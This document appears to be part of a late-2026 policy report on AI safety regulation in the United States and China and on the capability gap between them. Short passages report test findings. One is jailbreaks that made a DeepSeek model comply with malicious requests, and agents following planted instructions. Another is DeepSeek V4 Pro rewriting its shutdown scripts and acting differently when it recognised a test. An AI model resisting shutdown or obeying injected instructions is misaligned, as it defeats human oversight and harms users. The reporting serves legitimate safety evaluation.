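| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not published | Duty of care, power to block models |

Supporters of preemption have had to add more safety rules with each attempt, which shows that fear of China was not enough to win over Congress. Their proposals also compete with many others for attention. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

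### The states that went ahead

Newsom signed SB 53, a replacement for SB 1047, exactly one year after vetoing the earlier bill. The new law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out the old bill's release ban, shutdown requirement and annual audits.

The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Newsom still signed the new bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. It largely followed the advice of an expert panel he had appointed after the veto, which recommended concentrating on transparency. The argument about China was also weaker against this bill, because having to publish documents hardly slows companies down.

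New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and removed the release ban. She signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the requirement for outside audits that California had dropped.

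These states ignored the China argument when they chose to legislate. The argument might still have affected what they enacted, since both governors removed the provisions most likely to delay a model. But both states also had large technology industries, and companies gave the governors many reasons to soften the bills.

### The order Trump would not sign

In spring 2026 the White House drafted an executive order on the security of advanced AI in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first refused to release it to the public. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but dropped it a few hours beforehand, saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

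This is the best evidence in this history that competition changed a decision, because Trump gave it as his reason the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also attributes the withdrawal to concerns about American competitiveness. Sacks had reportedly objected beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He opposed strict rules on several grounds, so he may have picked the one most likely to persuade Trump.

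Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which officials can examine a developer's strongest models up to 30 days before public release, and it explicitly creates no licensing or pre-approval power, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) called even this an "about-face" for an administration that had cited the race with China as a reason to leave developers alone.

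CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had agreed to.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, his Commerce Department used a very similar power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that officials asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company did not agree. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls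 on Anthropic* reported that a White House official later called the next step "a last resort".

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, including access for its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos again on June 26, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for releases. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable's users had been without it for 18 days, and some waited longer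 because access returned gradually.

Commerce had sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that the letter cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
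- An export regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds are doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation concerns spies in particular countries, but the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

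Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model probably shouldn't count as controlled technology just because a rival with access can copy it through distillation, as the government could argue. It compares distillation to reverse engineering. Export rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States don't cover the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

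A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, so the court may not rule on the main question. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had also acted without consulting other departments, and that a senior official told Congress the department didn't need to consult them.

The episode was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It shows that rivalry with foreign powers can support strict regulation when officials fear that an adversary will use an American model, although the rivalry works against regulation when they fear that an adversary will build a better one.

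Some people also used competition to argue against the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked Commerce what its action meant for American competitiveness. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

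Sacks, who had accused Biden of hamstringing American companies with a reporting rule, supported an order that shut down an American company's best product. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes the same change among Trump's supporters in venture capital. Perhaps they thought the danger behind the order was more urgent, but fear of losing to China seems unlikely to have been their main reason for opposing Biden's much milder rule.

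### A voluntary accord in place of a law

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed the idea. Two days later, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". He warned that regulation could let China overtake America, and he wanted companies to police themselves.

On September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of safeguards:

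1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and tries to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

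The third layer resembles the audits in Illinois's new law, but Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit. The accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted. A company could therefore meet all four conditions by using a lenient evaluator without anyone outside knowing.

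The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Competition with China probably had a moderate influence on the choice of a voluntary agreement. Trump has said repeatedly that rules could make America lose the lead, but he also generally dislikes regulating business, and arranging a ceremony with six famous executives was much easier than passing a law.

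### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new majority will probably demand more in return for overriding state laws, because House Democrats quickly rejected the June draft. It will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

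Trump softened his position slightly in early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). That condition would allow any rule that caused little delay. On November 19, however, he returned to his earlier position and told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

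Amodei published detailed proposals for a federal law at the end of November. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The best-known attack came from Sacks, who accused Anthropic of trying to profit from regulation, an argument that didn't depend on competition with China. In any case, nobody expected the outgoing Congress to pass a major AI law in its last few weeks.

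### Campaign money

The largest political fund against state AI laws is Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched it in August 2025, and it had raised about $125 million by the end of that year. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs and had put roughly $65 million into them by February 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

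Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In November 2025 the group's leaders said that laws like his would open the door for China to win the AI race. The group then paid for advertisements that attacked Bores over his past job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for the immigration authorities. It evidently thought Democratic voters in Manhattan cared more about immigration than about losing to China.

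That contest suggests that the China argument is aimed mostly at officials and journalists, though it is only one case, and super PACs often attack candidates on whatever subject polls best. The money could also influence AI law without changing anyone's mind about China, since a legislator who sees a colleague attacked with millions of dollars in ads may decide not to sponsor a safety bill.

### What Americans tell pollsters

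Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded to help America compete with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. However, the question didn't mention China, and some people may have been thinking mainly about their personal data.

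The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned a summer 2024 YouGov poll of about 1,000 Americans that did mention China. Half said the United States should use its lead, through safety restrictions and demanding tests, to stop any country from building a very powerful AI. Only 23% wanted to build such an AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. In another question, 75% preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being first, but the wording was loaded because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

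Both polls are old by AI standards, and neither specified how much slower progress would be. Someone who would accept a two-month delay might not accept a two-year one. But the majorities are large enough that public opinion does not explain why federal safety law has advanced so little. Voters may support a policy without basing their vote on it, and Smith observes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign.

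### Where the argument works

The China argument has done more than a little to hold back safety rules only in decisions that Trump made. A president can act on one worry without bargaining with anyone. Legislators have to satisfy people who care about children, jobs, musicians or their state's independence, and those concerns have outweighed the fear of China each time Congress has had to choose. The argument is therefore more effective at stopping federal rules than at removing state ones, because a reluctant president can block a bill, but only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law.

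A rule's chance of passing also seems to depend on how much it would slow developers. Three states have enacted rules that take developers little time, but no legislature has yet enacted a release ban or a waiting period. That fits the idea that competition with China is mainly an obstacle to rules that cause delays, but strict rules also cost companies more money, so companies would fight them harder even without that competition.

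The argument about competition with China may have had its greatest effect on bills that nobody introduced. A legislator who expects to be accused of helping China may leave out a waiting period from the start, so the omission never shows up in a vote or veto. Counting decisions therefore probably understates the argument's influence, though by much less than counting speeches overstates it, since politicians and companies brought up China even when they had already made up their minds.

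## Does China face the same pressure, and does it regulate less?

China controls what AI products tell the public far more tightly than the United States does, and it requires companies to get official clearance before launching a chatbot. But it has few binding rules against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Its developers also compete hard, with fewer chips and much less revenue than the leading American ones. The claim that Beijing won't restrain its own companies is therefore wrong about content, though until mid-2026 it was mostly right about catastrophic risks. Since then, several Chinese developers have become more careful, largely by choice.

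### What a company must do before launch

The main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can test the product and hold it back, so registration works much like a licence. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the process hasn't stopped companies from launching products.

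A national standard describes the tests a company should run first. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers, but not biological weapons or loss of control. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

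Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with a visible notice where people might be misled and a hidden marker in the file. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance, for breaking the labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as a main reason enforcement intensified that year.

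The 2023 measures don't cover AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use an unregistered dangerous model internally, for example to build its successor. Officials also haven't used their powers to stop companies from publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable.

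### China's place on the ladder

China's position on the ladder of safety rules depends on which harm the rules are meant to prevent.

| Type of rule | Content and data security | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Not required | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Serious network incidents, within four hours at most | No separate duty |
| Testing before release | Required | Recommended |
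| Outside checks | The regulator can test the service | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | Yes, through registration | No explicit power |
| Waiting period or pause | None | None |

Chinese law lets the government block an AI release over its content, while no American state has the power to block a release. But for catastrophic risks, California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, and China does not.

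However, the CAC could become stricter quickly. It already examines products before launch, so it could add tests for biological weapons or hacking risks to the registration process without a new agency. American officials would probably need Congress to pass a law before they could do the same.

### New measures in 2026

The most important new document on extreme risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. Its preface warns that AI is starting to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

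The framework is advice, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Earlier versions could also be vague about remedies. The 2025 version warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found its proposed response "unsatisfying" because it only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

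Binding rules have changed less. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, a sign of continued policy attention according to *AI Safety in China #23*. A final regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same source describes a standards body's 90-page report on AI agents, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

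The courts have added some legal pressure. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. That might deter carelessness, but like any liability rule, it applies only after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it.

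Officials have also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. The reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gave no timetable. Such plans warrant caution because China's cabinet listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

### How careful are Chinese developers?

Most Chinese developers published very little about safety until late 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Zhipu signed the international commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which called for a published safety framework by February 2025, but missed the deadline.

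The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Of the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies xAI and Meta also got a D. The institute chose the criteria, and companies that publish more tend to do better, so the grades partly measure openness. Still, the main divide seems to have been between three American companies and everyone else, rather than between America and China.

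Several Chinese companies have since done more:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. It had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test the model before release, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages.
- Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.
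- MiniMax found that its M4 model could break some published encryption schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure. It removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

MiniMax's restriction should make misuse by criminals harder. It may not reassure American officials, who could see it as reserving strong hacking tools for organisations close to the Chinese state. Chinese authorities similarly regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a national security risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

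### DeepSeek's release policy

On December 3, 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each one, staff compare a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

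| Tier | How dangerous the model's abilities are | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below leading closed models | After a red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Only if the analysis also documents a safety margin below the red lines |

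DeepSeek's rule for L3 models goes further than anything Chinese law is known to require, but the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of these models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, product, safety and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when they conflict with profit.

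A model's tier also depends on how capable rivals' models are. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 65 on some measure of hacking ability, while the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. The DeepSeek model is L2. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's competitor clause uses the same marginal-risk reasoning and has the same weakness, which is that the least careful developer can loosen the checks that others apply.

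### What outside testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

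CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the model it tested is now old. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service, but anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, so the test was realistic for that kind of use.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, for a newer test of its V4 Pro model. Concordia designed the tests and published the results in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) without letting DeepSeek review or block them. The August version of V4 Pro was much safer than the April one. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself.

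The results on loss of control were mixed. The model had limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it rewrote its shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, so its behaviour in real use could differ. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

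Under DeepSeek's own policy, this model would probably count as L1, because Concordia AI judged its dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area. It could then go through standard procedures, despite the shutdown results. DeepSeek says that a model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities, but the tiers seem to measure only abilities.

A company's announcement can also be a poor guide to how its model behaves. Thorbecke reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model did as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks and refused none of the hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot may have removed other abilities, but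 the cuts evidently didn't go very far.

Progress has also varied by type of risk. According to a May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse are improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates".

### Why safeguards don't survive an open release

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests. The company can also filter questions and answers, ban suspicious customers, and fix weaknesses quickly. When someone downloads the weights, only the refusal training still applies, and further training can remove it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that neither existing safeguards nor existing regulations can contain the resulting risks.

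According to Concordia AI, attackers who adapted their methods to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain for biological risks. A person running the weights at home would not have these guardrails.

Publishing a model's weights limits what any Chinese regulator can do afterward. The CAC can order a company to shut down an online service, but it can't recall files from computers in other countries. An order to add new safeguards would protect only people who chose to download the new version. A rule on open-weight models therefore has to take effect before publication, and Chinese law has no catastrophic-risk test at that stage.

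### Chinese versions of the race argument

Some people in China make the same argument about competition with the United States. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued in 2023 that failing to develop AI would be the greatest insecurity. Framework 3.0 is milder. It gives development and safety equal weight, but in the next phrase calls innovation the first priority.

Officials may also see extreme risks as less urgent than American researchers do. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. A government with this view has less reason to accept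 delays in AI development, whatever the United States does.

A rule that kept the best models closed would also conflict with Beijing's strategy of spreading open ones, which has already put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, as Tech Policy Press notes.

### Chips, prices and shareholders

Chip shortages affect safety in two opposite ways. They slow Chinese developers down, which leaves more time to understand each model. But they also make it harder to set aside chips for safety tests, because the same chips are needed to train models and serve customers. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. A company in that position would struggle to find the compute for monitoring like OpenAI's.

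The chip shortage may also encourage Chinese companies to release their models openly, because a developer doesn't need more chips to gain users who run the model on their own hardware. If so, American export controls could be pushing these companies towards the kind of release that is hardest to make safe.

Price competition leaves little money for precautions. In May 2024, after DeepSeek launched a very cheap model, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97% and Baidu made two models free. Open weights keep prices low because any cloud company can host a published model and undercut the company that trained it.

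Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Together they raised about $1.2 billion, around 1.5% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million over nine months. Accounting charges explain part of both losses, but neither company could fund itself from sales.

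Shareholders in companies like these are mostly paying for future growth, so a delayed model could hurt these companies more than it would hurt a profitable business such as Tencent. Small companies also lack Anthropic's cash reserves, so they have to keep investors interested for the next time they raise money, and a popular open release is good advertising. But after going public, Zhipu still staged its release of GLM 5.3 and MiniMax still restricted M4. Public companies can evidently be cautious, though nobody knows what these two would have done as private companies.

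### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

Chinese leaders say they want more AI and want it under human control. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

Beijing rejected Amodei's September essay two days after he published it. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, the state-run *Global Times* reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

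The objection is self-interested, but it has some merit. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. If Beijing accepted that plan, it would be agreeing to stay behind. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a plan could even backfire by raising Chinese enmity.

Beijing has not offered to slow down. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), Trump wrote before Xi's September visit to Washington that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. When Amodei said in December that America should not pause unless China did too, the *Global Times* quoted a Chinese professor who accused him of using safety for zero-sum ends.

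### How much restraint can Washington expect?

The best reason to expect strict regulation from Beijing is that it has been willing to hurt its own companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's IPO, which was set to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Thorbecke argues that officials obsessed with control have little reason to tolerate AI that might threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. A government that can block a chatbot for giving a political answer can also block one for helping users make a biological weapon, once it decides to check for that.

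The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches seriously while China's developers have worse safety practices than even xAI. It says that binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would be a real signal. DeepSeek's policy and Tencent's report have narrowed the gap in safety practices, but these are company decisions that the companies can reverse.

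Even under a binding law, the Party could exempt any project it considered vital, and China has no independent courts or free press to expose a company that broke the rules with official approval. American safety rules have weaknesses too, but whistleblowers, journalists and rival politicians make it harder to keep an exemption secret.

AISI and CAISI can download open-weight Chinese models and measure their safeguards without the developer's cooperation, whereas they usually need an American company's cooperation to study its closed models in depth. But they can't see what DeepSeek or Alibaba runs internally, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

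The China argument is therefore weakest against milder rules, such as requirements for outside testing and published safety documents. Tencent and DeepSeek have already accepted such tests and published such documents, although the United States has no matching law. American officials have no good evidence that Beijing would hold its developers back for the same reasons if the United States adopted blocking powers and waiting periods. The planned Chinese AI law could provide some evidence if it covers models that companies use only internally and requires tests for catastrophic risks before companies publish weights.

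## Would stricter rules cost the United States its lead?

The safety rules that American states have already enacted would probably shorten the United States' lead over China by only a few days. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would shorten it by perhaps two to six weeks for each new generation of models, and a long pause by the United States alone could erase it. In mid-2026 the best American models were roughly three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China.

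### The lead in months

Trackers usually measure the lead by counting the months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

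CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rates each task's difficulty by which models can solve it, then places all the models on one scale. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of one to one), the higher-scoring model would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91% of them.

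CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released a stronger model, GLM-5.2, in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was still a little longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

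Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from an estimated six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

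| Chinese models compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |

Amodei's figure of six to 12 months is therefore somewhat high for the summer of 2026. The gap may have started to widen again since then. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

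### Why the estimates disagree

Easy tests hide the gap. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and several American models the same tests, with these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths competition | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Turning a known software flaw into an attack | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

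On CAISI's program-rewriting test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6, although Zhipu described its coding as somewhere between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. This test is probably the fairest of the four because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so no developer can train a model on the questions. Someone who looked only at the maths and science scores could conclude that China had caught up.

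Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Kimi K3 with American models on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot released scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5, the best American model, on only 12, even though Moonshot chose which scores to release.

Some trackers report the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The percentage depends on how hard the tests are, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

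Even on a single index, the estimated lead depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average since January 2026, and by four months. It also calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The two estimates probably differ because progress comes in jumps. If the leading company gained 8 points in one release four months ago, its rival is four months behind but would need about seven months to catch up at the average pace.

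Distillation may make Chinese models look stronger on everyday tasks than they are on harder ones. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In a 32-step test on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treated this weakness as support for the allegation that Moonshot had distilled American models. That is somewhat plausible, since American companies block many hacking requests and so leave less to copy.

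The weakness didn't last, whatever caused it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, less than six months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

Most comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with public models while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, and the hacking scores above show how much an unreleased model can change the comparison. Chinese companies also hold models back, as Alibaba and MiniMax did this year, so the hidden part of the American lead is hard to estimate. That hidden part matters a lot for recursive self-improvement, because developers use their internal models to build the next ones.

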